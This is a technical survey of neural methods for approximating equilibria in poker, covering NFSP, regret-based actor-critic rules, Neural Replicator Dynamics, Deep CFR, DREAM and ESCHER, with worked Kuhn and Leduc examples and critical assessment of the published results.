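Simulations with XFP help to separate the causes by keeping every other step exact. When each new best response had a constant weight instead of one that shrinks as 1/t, exploitability leveled off but did not diverge. With smaller constant weights, learning was slower at first, but final exploitability was lower. When the best response sometimes chose random actions, progress slowed but continued at every noise level tested. Fictitious play is therefore less sensitive to an imperfect best response than to a constant weight, which gradually discounts older responses.

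### Why DQN failed

Heinrich and Silver trained DQN in self-play on Leduc to test whether ordinary reinforcement learning was enough. They used the NFSP program with the mixing probability set to 1, so the agents always played their approximate best responses. The second network still learned the agent's average behaviour but did not affect play. They tried twelve combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory type, and compared the best one with NFSP.

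DQN's greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, remained highly exploitable. This was predictable because even three-card poker has no deterministic equilibrium. More informatively, DQN's average policy did not approach equilibrium either.

In principle, DQN also learns a best response to what its opponents have done, because it trains on stored experience. Heinrich and Silver attribute its failure to the quality of that experience. Agents that always play greedily produce similar hands over long periods, covering few situations. A Kuhn player who currently folds every Queen to a bet learns what calling would win only when random exploration makes it call. When the policy changes abruptly, so do the data, and the network has to relearn values for which it had stopped seeing data. NFSP's agents mostly play an average strategy that changes more and more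 slowly, so they keep visiting a wide range of situations and their data change gradually.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Setting the mixing probability to 1 changes both the variety of the data and the opponent each agent learns to answer, from a slowly changing average to a policy that can change abruptly. The cycle in the Kuhn example would occur even with perfect data. The DQN comparison favours the data explanation, because the best of the twelve configurations used a sliding window for the first memory, although some of the others used a reservoir, which keeps experience against both old and new opponents.

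The difficulty extends beyond DQN. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a single learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, states that standard reinforcement learning in self-play is not guaranteed to become less exploitable with more training.

### Limit hold'em against the 2014 programs

For limit hold'em, Heinrich and Silver gave the network raw cards and bets and tried nine configurations by hand. The agent they chose kept 600,000 records in its first memory and 30 million in its second. The second memory used the reservoir that favours recent records, even though that version had been noisy in Leduc. Each new record entered with a probability of at least one in four, so the memory behaved like an ordinary reservoir for the first 120 million records and began to favour recent ones only after that.

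During training, they periodically tested three of the agent's policies in 25,000-hand matches against SmooCT, a program from their earlier work on tree search. The average policy improved steadily and levelled off at a loss of about 50 mbb/h. A greedy version of it, which always takes the average policy's most probable action, lost about 20 mbb/h. The best-response policy fluctuated, mostly between losing 50 mbb/h and breaking even.

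They then played the greedy version against all three of the top programs from the 2014 competition:

| Opponent | NFSP's result (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

These results date from 2016, when the best limit programs still relied on hand-built card groupings and a network that started from raw cards was a novelty. A CFR solution to the game had appeared the year before.

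### Whether NFSP "approached" superhuman play

Heinrich and Silver wrote that the limit hold'em agent "approached the performance" of superhuman programs. This is a fair description of its match results against two of the three opponents. Programs in the top half of the 2014 field beat one another by up to 50 mbb/h, so losses of 14 and 17 are small. If the ± figures are standard errors, the loss to Hyperborean is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. The loss to Escabeche is harder to describe as close. Escabeche won the two-player limit event at the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and it beat NFSP by about as much as expert players usually win in high-stakes online games.

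The results are much weaker evidence of how close the agent was to equilibrium. In NFSP, the average policy should approach equilibrium, and that policy lost about 50 mbb/h to SmooCT. The better results came from its greedy version, which never randomizes. Never randomizing probably helped by removing the small probabilities that the network wrongly gave to bad actions. It also makes a player predictable, but the competition programs could not exploit this because they did not adapt during a match.

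Only exploitability would have shown how much an opponent could gain from that predictability, and Heinrich and Silver measured it only in Leduc. An exact method for computing it in limit hold'em was already available. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, had used it to evaluate more than three dozen policies, and found that a less exploitable policy does not always do better in a tournament. Good match results are therefore not safe evidence of low exploitability either.

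Applying their method to a neural network would have taken a great deal of computation. One of its shortcuts works only for a policy that plays hands the same way when they differ only in suit, and a network trained on raw cards need not do this. Without the shortcut, the network must be run on all 3.194×10¹⁴ information states. With 1.87 million weights, this takes about 6×10²⁰ multiplications, or nearly two years at ten trillion per second. Local best response, published the same year, would have given a lower bound on exploitability with far less computation.

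### NFSP as a baseline

NFSP became the standard baseline for learning poker without abstraction, and later methods overtook it. Its scores in later papers depend on how carefully researchers set it up. In *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) report that NFSP failed to approach equilibrium in Othello on a 4×4 board and needed more than 3,000 iterations to converge on matching pennies, a game with two choices per player, where exact fictitious play needed 200.

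The need for random play cannot explain NFSP's failure in Othello, because the game has no hidden information. Zhang and colleagues blame the DQN component, which learns from stored games while the opponent keeps changing. But they gave the memory used to learn best responses 4 million records and the memory of the agent's own past play only 400,000, whereas in the original Leduc agent the memory of past play was ten times the larger of the two. They also started exploration at 0.6 instead of 0.06. Their version of NFSP therefore learned its best responses from much older games and kept a much shorter record of its own past play, both of which the original design was meant to avoid.

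## Actor-critic methods built on regret

An NFSP agent plays the average of its past policies, so it needs two networks and a long record of its own play. In 2018, Srinivasan and colleagues tested simpler agents that learn only from their latest hands and play their current policy. These agents use actor-critic methods, which are standard in reinforcement learning. Srinivasan and colleagues showed that such methods compute a rescaled form of the regret that CFR minimizes. They also published a proof that their methods keep regret low, but later had to correct it.

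### Actor and critic

An actor-critic agent trains two neural networks: an actor, which represents the policy, and a critic, which estimates expected winnings. The actor takes an information state as input and outputs one number per action, called a logit. The softmax function then makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. After a batch of hands, the agent takes a policy gradient step, adjusting the actor's weights slightly in the direction that would most increase its winnings according to the critic's estimates.

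The step depends on the advantage of each action. Let q(s, a) be the expected winnings from taking action a in information state s and then following the current policy, and let v(s) be the average of q(s, a) weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The advantage is A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s).

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker checks with the Queen and faces a bet from an opponent who bets every Jack and every King. Calling breaks even on average, and folding loses one chip. A player who calls half the time loses half a chip on average, so calling has an advantage of +1/2 and folding −1/2.

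Srinivasan and colleagues used A2C, a common method, as a baseline. Its critic estimates only v(s), and each update uses only the action the agent took. Their own critics estimate q(s, a) for every action, so one visit to an information state also updates the policy for actions the agent did not take. These critics learn from the final result of each hand, unlike NFSP's value network.

### An advantage is a rescaled regret

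The value that CFR computes for an action, called its counterfactual value, is a sum over the situations h that the player cannot tell apart in state s. Let η₋ᵢ(h) be the probability that chance and the opponent lead to h, and u(h, a) the player's expected winnings after taking a there. The counterfactual value is:

$$v^c(s,a)=\sum_{h\in s}\eta_{-i}(h)\,u(h,a)$$

The critic estimates the average result once the player has reached s, so it weights each situation by its probability given s. That probability also depends on ηᵢ(h), the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead to h:

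$$q(s,a)=\sum_{h\in s}\frac{\eta_i(h)\,\eta_{-i}(h)}{\sum_{h'\in s}\eta_i(h')\,\eta_{-i}(h')}\,u(h,a)$$

With perfect recall, the player has taken the same earlier actions in every situation in s. The factor ηᵢ(h) is therefore the same throughout and cancels. Write B(s) for the sum of η₋ᵢ(h) over the situations in s, which is the total probability that chance and the opponent lead there. Then q(s, a) = vᶜ(s, a)/B(s). Dividing the policy's average value in the same way gives:

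$$A(s,a)=\frac{v^c(s,a)-v^c(s)}{B(s)}$$

The numerator is the immediate counterfactual regret, the amount CFR adds to an action's running total in one iteration. In the Kuhn example, the two possible deals each have probability 1/6 and the opponent bets with both cards, so B is 1/3. The counterfactual value is 0 for calling and −1/6 for the policy, so the regret for not calling is 1/6. Dividing by 1/3 gives the advantage of 1/2.

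The rescaling matters when the opponent's policy changes. If the opponent stops betting the Jack in the second iteration while the first player still calls half the time, the opponent bets only with the King. B then falls to 1/6, and calling has an advantage of −1/2 and a regret of −1/12. Over the two iterations, the advantages of calling sum to zero, while its regrets sum to 1/12. CFR's total regret is the better guide because, against an opponent who bluffs half the time, calling loses 2/3 of a chip on average and folding loses a whole chip.

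However, advantages are easier to learn from sampled hands, because the critic only needs to average the results of hands that reached s. Versions of CFR that sample hands also divide each result by the probability of the player's own actions. If the player checks the Queen one time in ten and then calls half the time, a 2-chip win counts as 2/(0.1 × 0.5) = 40 chips. Srinivasan and colleagues describe their agents as a form of sampled CFR that avoids the noise from this division and can generalize between information states through a network.

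### Three update rules

Srinivasan and colleagues tested three rules for updating the actor. In the formulas below, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the actor's weights, and a superscript plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero.

$$\text{QPG}=\sum_a \nabla\pi(s,a)\,A(s,a)$$

$$\text{RPG}=-\sum_a \nabla\big(A(s,a)\big)^+$$

$$\text{RMPG}=\sum_a \nabla\pi(s,a)\,\big(A(s,a)\big)^+$$

Q-based policy gradient (QPG) is an ordinary policy gradient summed over all actions, known before this work as "mean actor-critic". The other two rules borrow from CFR's regret matching, which ignores actions whose total regret is negative. Regret policy gradient (RPG) minimizes the positive advantages as a loss. The sum of the positive parts of a series of regrets is never smaller than the positive part of their sum, so this loss is an upper bound on the quantity that regret matching uses. Regret matching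 policy gradient (RMPG) is QPG with the negative advantages set to zero.

RPG is almost the same rule as QPG. An action with a negative advantage contributes nothing to the RPG gradient. For an action with a positive advantage, the critic's estimate q(s, a) is a fixed number, so only v(s) changes with the actor's weights, and the contribution is:

$$-\nabla\big(q(s,a)-v(s)\big)=\nabla v(s)=\sum_b\nabla\pi(s,b)\,q(s,b)$$

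Every action with a positive advantage makes this same contribution. It equals the QPG gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so subtracting v(s) from every value does not change the gradient. The RPG gradient is therefore the QPG gradient multiplied by the number of such actions.

In this table, a Leduc player faces a bet and can fold, call or raise. The last three columns show how each rule would change the logits if the agent could adjust each logit separately.

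| Action | Probability | Value | Advantage | QPG | RPG | RMPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0.2 | −1 | −1.9 | −0.380 | −0.760 | −0.076 |
| Call | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.050 | +0.100 | −0.140 |
| Raise | 0.3 | 2 | 1.1 | +0.330 | +0.660 | +0.216 |

Calling and raising both have positive advantages, so RPG takes exactly twice the QPG step. RMPG treats every negative advantage as zero, so it barely lowers the logit for folding, even though folding is by far the worst choice.

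With only two actions, as in Kuhn poker, RPG and QPG make the same update, because exactly one action has a positive advantage whenever the two differ in value. RMPG's update equals QPG's multiplied by the current probability of the worse action. When the better action has probability 0.9, RMPG learns at a tenth of QPG's speed.

### Circling in matching pennies

Srinivasan and colleagues first studied their rules in small games without cards, such as matching pennies. Each player secretly picks heads or tails. One wins a chip if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players pick heads half the time.

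Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of heads. If both follow QPG with exact values and very small steps, their policies change at these rates:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=4x^2(1-x)^2(2y-1)\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-4y^2(1-y)^2(2x-1)$$

These equations keep the sum 1/(x(1−x)) + 1/(y(1−y)) constant. The sum is 8 at the equilibrium and larger everywhere else, so players who start away from the equilibrium never reach it. If they start at x = 0.9 and y = 0.5, the second player moves towards tails until y is 0.1 and x has fallen to 0.5. The first player then moves to x = 0.1, the second moves back towards heads, and both eventually return to where they started.

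The plots by Srinivasan and colleagues show this circling for the current RPG policies. The average policies approached equilibrium in every game they tried, including rock-paper-scissors and a version of it with uneven payoffs. But in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) tested the ordinary softmax policy gradient, which is the same rule as QPG, on another uneven version of rock-paper-scissors, and its average policy settled away from the equilibrium.

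This problem cannot occur in matching pennies. Dividing the first equation by 4x²(1−x)² leaves 2y − 1 on the right and a function of x alone on the left. The left side integrates to zero over a full circuit, so y must average exactly 1/2. This argument does not work with three actions. RPG and QPG can also differ with three actions, and the two groups used different payoffs, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. The results still show that averaging does not always fix circling in policy gradient methods.

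### Tests on Kuhn and Leduc

In their poker experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues did not use averaging. Their agents played the current policy, which had cycled in matching pennies. The cycling may have been reduced by an entropy bonus, which rewarded the actor for keeping its choices random, and by lowering the actor's learning rate to zero over 20 million steps. The experiments did not test how much either contributed.

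The agents received no card groupings and learned only from the hands they played. The actor and critic each had two hidden layers of 128 units. In each network, the connections between these two layers alone use 16,384 weights, far more than Leduc has information states. The Leduc program let agents attempt illegal actions and penalized them for it.

The results of individual hands varied so much that the critic needed many updates before each change to the policy. Srinivasan and colleagues tried six values for the number of critic updates and four batch sizes, along with different optimizers, learning rates and entropy bonuses. In every game they tried, the best combination used 128 critic updates per policy update and batches of four. Exploitability varied little across five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

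They scored the agents by NashConv in self-play and published the results as learning curves without a table of final scores. In two-player Leduc, over roughly 16 million hands, the outcome was:

- NFSP improved faster at first, and the new agents reached a comparable level later.
- All three new rules converged much faster than A2C.
- RMPG appeared to stop improving at a worse level than QPG and RPG.

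QPG and RPG performed similarly, and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the two rules are nearly identical. They do not explain why RMPG stalled, but possible causes are that it responds weakly to very bad actions and slows down near good policies.

The comparison with NFSP does not isolate the learning rule. The curves show the average policy for NFSP and the current policy for the other agents. NFSP also ran with settings from an earlier paper, while Srinivasan and colleagues tuned their own agents on the same games they reported scores for. *OpenSpiel* later published Leduc curves for the same family of methods, but each line averages an algorithm's five best seeds and settings, which makes algorithms with widely varying results look better.

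The second test used a fixed opponent, CFR500, which is the average policy after 500 iterations of CFR. In Leduc, QPG and RPG scored higher against it than A2C, and over longer training also higher than NFSP. The published scale for two-player Leduc in the original version of the paper runs from −7 to 0 chips per hand, so a higher score meant a smaller loss. A player who picks legal actions at random cannot lose more than 2.3736 chips per hand on average, so the low end of the scale may reflect penalties for illegal actions early in training.

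CFR500 is close to an equilibrium, so an agent can nearly break even against it by avoiding actions that lose chips outright and still be highly exploitable, like the Nit in Kuhn poker. The CFR500 result shows that QPG and RPG learned to avoid mistakes that lose chips more reliably than A2C did, but not that they were less exploitable than NFSP. In self-play, their exploitability was only comparable to NFSP's.

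### The corrected theorems

Srinivasan and colleagues claimed "previously unknown convergence guarantees" for their methods in the 2018 conference paper. They had proved bounds on a player's total regret over K steps that grew in proportion to √K, so average regret would shrink towards zero and the average policies of two such players would approach an equilibrium.

The proofs covered a simpler setting than the experiments. In the proofs, each player stores its action probabilities in a table, uses the exact gradient and takes steps that shrink as 1/√k, where k is the step number. After each step, the algorithm replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities. This is equivalent to running a known regret-minimizing method, generalized infinitesimal gradient ascent, separately at every information state.

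CFR's convergence theorem requires low counterfactual regret at every information state. The policy gradient at each state weights that regret by the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead there, and this probability changes during training. Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that a low weighted total implies a low unweighted one, which is false when some regrets are negative.

Suppose a player reaches an information state with probability 0.1 in every odd step and with probability 1 in every even step. The regret for not calling there is +0.1 in odd steps and −0.01 in even steps. Weighted by the reach probabilities, these regrets are +0.01 and −0.01, so their total stays near zero and the local method has nothing to correct. The unweighted total grows by 0.09 every two steps and reaches 45 after 1,000 steps.

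The corrected version of the first theorem adds a term for this possibility:

$$R_K\le\frac{|S|}{\eta_{\min}}\Big(\sqrt K+\big(\sqrt K-\tfrac12\big)|A|(\Delta r)^2\Big)+O(K)$$

Here |S| is the number of the player's information states, η_min is the lowest probability with which the player's own actions reach any of them during training, |A| is the number of actions and Δr is the range of possible rewards. The last term grows in proportion to K. Total regret cannot grow faster than that under any algorithm, because a player can regret at most Δr per step. A bound with this term therefore does not guarantee convergence.

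The second theorem concerned a stronger update that improves the policy at all information states at once. Its proof has the same gap, because the update weights each regret by 1/B(s), which also changes during training. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to repair the proofs but found a counterexample, a sequence of regrets that swings between positive and negative while shrinking in size. They do not know how often such sequences occur in practice. The correction removes the claim of convergence guarantees from the abstract and changes the introduction to say that actor-critic methods are related to regret minimization, not that they reduce to a form of it.

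The correction leaves the measured scores unchanged, but it removes the main theoretical reason to expect similar results in larger games. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) proves that a policy gradient player does approach an equilibrium if it trains against a best response to its own policy, as in CFR-BR. But computing an exact best response requires the full rules of the game, so this version is not model-free.

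Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) later provided a guarantee for self-play in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. Their method addresses the changing weights directly by using a higher learning rate the deeper a decision lies in the game. Early decisions change more slowly than later ones, so the probability of reaching a late decision stays nearly constant while the player learns what to do there. The method also adds a term to the payoffs that penalizes extreme policies, and it forces some exploration.

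The theorem guarantees only that, with high probability, at least one policy visited during training is close to the equilibrium of the altered game, which is near an equilibrium of the real game when the added term is small. Finding that policy requires computing exploitability regularly, which is impractical in a game as large as no-limit hold'em. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues stored policies in tables and used the same learning rate at every depth, which the theorem does not allow. In Kuhn, Leduc and two other small games, their method still had lower exploitability over 100 seeds than two versions of CFR that learn from sampled hands.

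### Neural replicator dynamics

Hennes and colleagues identified a different weakness in policy gradients, which affects even a player with a single decision to make. With softmax probabilities, a policy gradient step of size α changes the logit y(a) by α π(a) A(a). The factor π(a) means that an action the player rarely takes gains probability very slowly, however good it has become. Neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD) drops this factor:

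$$\text{policy gradient: } y(a)\leftarrow y(a)+\alpha\,\pi(a)A(a)\qquad \text{NeuRD: } y(a)\leftarrow y(a)+\alpha A(a)$$

For a neural network, the change takes one line of code, replacing ∇π(s, a) with ∇y(s, a) in the QPG formula. The name comes from evolutionary game theory, where replicator dynamics describes a strategy spreading through a population in proportion to how much better than average it does.

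NeuRD adapts much faster than the policy gradient when an opponent's policy changes. Suppose a Kuhn player has learned to bluff with the Jack only 1% of the time, and the opponent then starts folding so often that bluffing becomes worth one chip more than checking. With exact values and a step size of 0.1, NeuRD raises the bluffing probability to 50% in about 46 updates, while the policy gradient needs about 540. If the probability starts at 0.1%, NeuRD needs about 70 updates and the policy gradient about 5,000.

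Hennes and colleagues showed the effect in repeated matching pennies against an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They added a third action that always loses. The policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, even with the best step size for each game length. The standard Hedge algorithm, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its scaled total payoff, had constant regret.

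In the tabular case with a single decision, NeuRD is identical to Hedge. Used inside CFR at every information state, it therefore inherits CFR's guarantee that the players' average policies approach an equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* notes the practical benefit that NeuRD works with ordinary softmax policies, whereas the 2018 analysis needed a projection back to valid probabilities after every step.

The guarantee requires multiplying each advantage by B(s), which turns it back into a counterfactual regret. The neural version of NeuRD instead uses plain advantages at the information states reached in play. The player's own earlier choices affect how often each state is reached, so the weighting problem from the corrected theorems returns.

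Hennes and colleagues first compared the two updates in tabular form on Leduc, using exact counterfactual values and nine step sizes for each. NeuRD's average policy approached equilibrium faster and got closer to it. Since the updates differed only in the factor π(a), this is clean evidence that the factor slows learning in poker.

"Neural Replicator Dynamics" trained neural networks with 128 hidden units per layer on Kuhn, Leduc and a five-card version of Goofspiel, with 40 random initializations for each method. The agents played their current policies, with an entropy term added to the action values to keep the policies from cycling. NeuRD converged faster, reached a lower final NashConv in all three games, and was less sensitive to the size of the entropy term.

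The neural experiments exaggerate the benefit for ordinary poker because they reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 training iterations without resetting the policies. An agent that had learned never to fold the King then had to learn to fold it, and policy gradients handle this kind of change badly. The experiments also did not include NFSP or CFR in the comparison.

Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that dropping the factor π(a) makes the NeuRD update noisier when the agent learns from the sampled action alone, without a critic that values every action. Both methods then divide the result by the probability of the action taken. In the policy gradient this division cancels against π(a), but in NeuRD it remains, so a 2-chip win from an action with a probability of 0.01 enters the update as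 200 chips.

Morrill and colleagues proposed adding a constant to the probability in the denominator, up to a maximum of 1, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate. They tested this on two simple control tasks, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole on a cart. The largest constant, which makes the update almost the same as a policy gradient, gave roughly the best results. On the pole task, NeuRD did substantially worse than the policy gradient at every setting. Neither task has an opponent, so these tests don't cover the situation Hennes and colleagues designed NeuRD for, in which an opponent's policy changes.

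The poker agents of Hennes and colleagues avoided the division by using a critic that estimated the value of every action. But a critic can learn an action's value only from hands in which the agent takes it, so its estimates for rare actions are based on few results.

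## Neural networks in place of regret tables

Earlier programs grouped hands into buckets because CFR's table of regrets was too large to store. A neural network can replace the table if it learns to predict the total regrets, including those for situations the algorithm has never visited. A 2015 attempt used regression trees, but it relied on hand-crafted card features and ran only on toy games. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019), Brown, Lerer and colleagues instead trained a deep network on cards and bets, and tested it against players that used buckets.

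### How Deep CFR works

Their algorithm, Deep CFR, updates the two players in turn. In each iteration, it does the following for each player:

1. It plays through the game many times (10,000 in the main experiments). It draws the cards and the opponent's actions at random, but tries every action of the player it is updating. This scheme is called external sampling.
2. At each of the player's information states, it compares the result of every action with the average result of the current policy. It stores the differences in a memory, with the iteration number.
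3. At the opponent's information states, it stores the opponent's current action probabilities in a separate memory.
4. It trains a new network, starting from random weights, to predict the stored differences from the cards and the betting.
5. It applies regret matching to the network's predictions to get the player's next policy.

After the last iteration, Deep CFR trains one more network on the stored action probabilities. This network plays the average policy.

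Suppose a Kuhn player has checked the Queen, faces a bet and calls half the time. If the sampled opponent holds the King, folding loses 1 chip and calling loses 2, so the policy loses 1.5 on average. The program stores regrets of +0.5 for folding and −0.5 for calling. If the opponent holds the Jack, calling wins 2 and the policy wins 0.5 on average, so the program stores −1.5 for folding and +1.5 for calling. Because the network does not see the opponent's card, if the opponent bets both cards equally often, the network's best prediction for calling is the average of −0.5 and +1.5, which is +0.5.

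This average is an advantage, and adding up advantages can mislead when the opponent's policy changes. In the earlier Kuhn example, the opponent first bet both the Jack and the King, then only the King. The advantages of calling, +1/2 and −1/2, summed to zero, although CFR's total regret favoured calling. Deep CFR avoids the problem by keeping records from all iterations in one memory. The player reaches this decision twice as often when the opponent bets with two cards as when the opponent bets with one, so the memory holds about two records of +1/2 for each record of −1/2, and their average is about 1/6. CFR's total regret of 1/12, divided by the total probability of 1/2 that the deal and the opponent lead to this decision, is also 1/6. The divisor is the same for every action, so it cancels in regret matching.

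In practice, Brown and colleagues give later records more weight, in proportion to their iteration number. This speeds up learning but does not change the final result much. Three other choices mattered more:

- **Training from scratch.** Updating one network throughout, instead of starting again each iteration, raised final exploitability by about 50%.
- **Choosing the least bad action.** When no action has a positive predicted regret, Deep CFR picks the highest one. The standard rule, which chooses uniformly, also raised exploitability by about 50%.
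- **Reservoir memory.** Each memory holds up to 40 million records. If it kept only the most recent ones, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full, much as learning diverged in NFSP with a sliding window.

The players' average regret has a proven upper bound that shrinks as the network's error shrinks. The bound is proportional to the number of information states, so in a game with a billion of them it is too loose to show how good a trained policy is.

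### Against buckets in flop hold'em

Flop hold'em is limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round, with three shared cards. Xu and colleagues count 1.455 billion information states in the game, enough to require generalization but few enough that researchers can measure exploitability. The network had 98,948 weights, about one for every 14,700 information states.

Deep CFR's network received no measure of hand strength as input. It did learn separate representations for each card's rank, suit and identity and add them together, so its design built in the similarity between cards of the same rank or suit. NFSP's original input for limit hold'em did not indicate which cards shared a rank or suit.

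The bucketed players used k-means on poker-specific features to group the game's decisions into clusters, with 40,000 in the smallest version. Deep CFR was about as exploitable as the player with 3.6 million clusters. It reached that level after visiting far fewer game situations, but training and running the network took a lot of computing time that a table does not need.

The finished network had about 36 times fewer weights than the player it tied had clusters, but this does not mean that Deep CFR needed less memory to train. Its three memories, one of regrets for each player and one of action probabilities, could hold 120 million records in total, or about 33 for each of those clusters.

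Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 mbb/h and NFSP reached 47. Brown and colleagues add up exploitability over the two seats, so the usual average would be about 18.5 and 23.5. Five runs of Deep CFR had a standard deviation of 2.25 mbb/h, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison was also fairer to NFSP than most, because both methods used the same network design and the NFSP score was the best from a search over training settings.

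### Against buckets in limit hold'em

Brown and colleagues then tested Deep CFR and NFSP in full limit hold'em against three bucketed players they had trained with a sampled form of CFR. The table gives the results in mbb/h, each with an uncertainty of ±2.

| Opponent | Deep CFR | NFSP |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced game with 3.3 million information states | +6 | −40 |
| Reduced game with 33 million information states | −6 | −49 |
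| Reduced game with 330 million information states | −11 | −55 |
| Deep CFR | | −43 |

Deep CFR beat the smallest bucketed player and lost to the other two. All three margins were small compared with the 40 to 60 mbb/h an expert usually wins. Brown and colleagues note that Polaris, a 2007 program whose largest reduced games were about the size of the third opponent's, beat professionals by about 52 mbb/h after corrections for luck.

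The results also show almost no sign of the cycles that can make match results misleading. Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 and lost to the largest bucketed player by 11. These margins suggest that NFSP should lose to that player by about 54, and it lost by 55.

The test left out the strongest available opponents. Hyperborean's 2011 reduced game was about 18 times the size of the largest one in the test, and a near-perfect solution to the whole game had existed since 2015. The limit hold'em results also include no exploitability scores. The 2019 results showed that a network without poker features could match a fairly large hand-built grouping, but not that learned generalization was better than the best grouping.

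### Why Deep CFR is not model-free

Deep CFR needs no state abstraction, but it is not model-free. Its external sampling has to try every action from the same point in the same hand, so it needs a simulator that can return to a past situation. A player at a real table who folds cannot go back and find out what a call would have won.

An alternative is outcome sampling, which plays one action at each decision. To correct for the actions it did not try, it divides each result by the probability of having sampled it, which is called importance weighting. Suppose an action is always worth 1 chip and the program tries it 5% of the time. The program records 1/0.05 = 20 chips when it tries the action and 0 otherwise. The average is correct, but the standard deviation is 4.4 chips. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 chips takes about 1,900 visits to that decision, even though the action's result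 never varies.

The problem grows with every decision in the hand because the probabilities multiply. Programs usually limit it by mixing in random play. A program that plays randomly 60% of the time and has three legal actions takes each one with a probability of at least 0.2. A Leduc player can face up to four decisions in a hand, so the probability of a given sequence of that player's actions can be as low as 0.2⁴, and the correction can multiply a result by up to 625. In limit hold'em, a player can face up to twelve decisions, and the correction can reach about 244 million. These are worst cases, since some decisions have only two legal actions.

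### DREAM: a baseline to reduce the noise

Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020), in *DREAM*, tested Deep CFR with outcome sampling and found that it performed poorly. Their own method, DREAM, keeps outcome sampling but adds a network Q that predicts the value of every action. Only the prediction's error is then divided by the sampling probability. For an action a that the program tries with probability ξ, the estimate is:

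$$\tilde v(a)=Q(a)+\frac{\hat v-Q(a)}{\xi}$$

Here v̂ is the estimated result of the rest of the hand. For actions the program did not try, the estimate is simply Q(a).

In the example above, suppose Q predicts 0.8 instead of the true value of 1. The program records 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8 chips when it tries the action and 0.8 otherwise. The average is still 1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.87, so 76 visits are enough instead of 1,900. As with AIVAT, a poor prediction leaves more noise but does not bias the estimate.

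The prediction network Q takes both players' private cards as input, so training it requires access to the opponent's hand. Self-play provides this, but an agent learning from games against strangers would not see the cards of opponents who fold. The policy itself uses only what the player can see.

DREAM's baseline removes only some of the importance weighting. The player's own sampling probabilities determine how often it reaches each information state, so DREAM weights each training record by the inverse of the probability that the player took the actions leading there. If that probability was 4%, the record counts 25 times as much as one from the start of the hand. This weighting adds noise that even a perfect Q would not remove.

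In Leduc, DREAM needed about a hundredth as many samples as NFSP and performed as well as a version of Deep CFR that used a simulator. For a fair comparison with Deep CFR, Steinberger and colleagues gave it 346 playthroughs per iteration and DREAM 900, so that both visited about the same number of game situations.

In flop hold'em, DREAM reached a much lower exploitability than NFSP after several days of training. Steinberger and colleagues estimated exploitability by training an attacker, which took 12 hours per measurement and gives only a lower bound, so their scores are not comparable with Deep CFR's 37 mbb/h. They also took NFSP's settings from limit hold'em, while Brown and colleagues had searched for settings that suited flop hold'em.

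### ESCHER: predictions instead of importance weights

*ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) removed importance weighting with two changes. The first was to use a value network's predictions directly as the estimates for every action, including the one the program tried. In the example, ESCHER would record 0.8 every time. This estimate has no noise, but playing more hands will not correct any error in it unless the network improves. McAleer and colleagues show that such errors can add to a player's regret in proportion to their size.

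ESCHER also changes how the program explores. While updating a player, it samples that player's actions from a fixed policy, in practice a uniform one, while the opponent plays its current policy. The player's own chance of reaching a given information state is therefore the same in every iteration, so the regrets recorded there are all scaled by the same constant, which cancels in regret matching. The 2018 proofs for policy gradient methods failed because the weights changed. With exact values, ESCHER keeps regret low with high probability.

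Most hands sampled uniformly provide little information about the situations that good players reach. A uniform player folds a third of the time whenever it can fold, call or raise. If a limit hold'em player faces one bet in each of the four rounds and has to call every time to see the showdown, uniform sampling gets there one time in 81, whether the player holds two aces or a hand it should have folded at the start. The theoretical limit on regret gets worse in proportion to how rarely the least-visited information state is sampled. ESCHER also needs a separate set of hands, played with the current policies, to train its value network.

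McAleer and colleagues measured the variance of the regret estimates in Leduc, using exact values in place of the networks:

| Method | Variance of the regret estimates |
|---|---|
| ESCHER | 5.3 |
| DREAM | 280 |
| ESCHER with reach weighting restored | 330 |
| Outcome sampling | 2,200 |

With exact predictions, restoring only the reach weights, which are based on the player's own chance of reaching each decision, made ESCHER about as noisy as DREAM. In Leduc, these weights therefore cause almost all of DREAM's remaining noise.

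Despite its lower variance, ESCHER was only competitive with DREAM and outcome sampling on exploitability in Leduc in the same test, which stored regrets in a table. McAleer and colleagues expected noise to matter more when training networks, and they tested this on versions of tic-tac-toe, Hex and chess with hidden pieces. ESCHER won over 90% of its chess games against DREAM and NFSP, although DREAM was trained less per iteration there to avoid running out of memory.

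The ESCHER paper started its search for training settings from ones that worked in flop hold'em, but reported no poker results for the neural version. ESCHER did not outperform simpler policy gradient methods in a later 7,000-run comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, which also used games other than poker.

### Newer versions tested on poker

By 2025, these methods were used as baselines. Xu and colleagues pointed out that they imitate early forms of CFR, although faster variants had existed for years. The faster variants are hard to combine with one large memory because they change the running regret totals at every iteration. CFR+, for example, resets negative totals to zero, so an action that used to be bad can return to the policy as soon as it becomes good.

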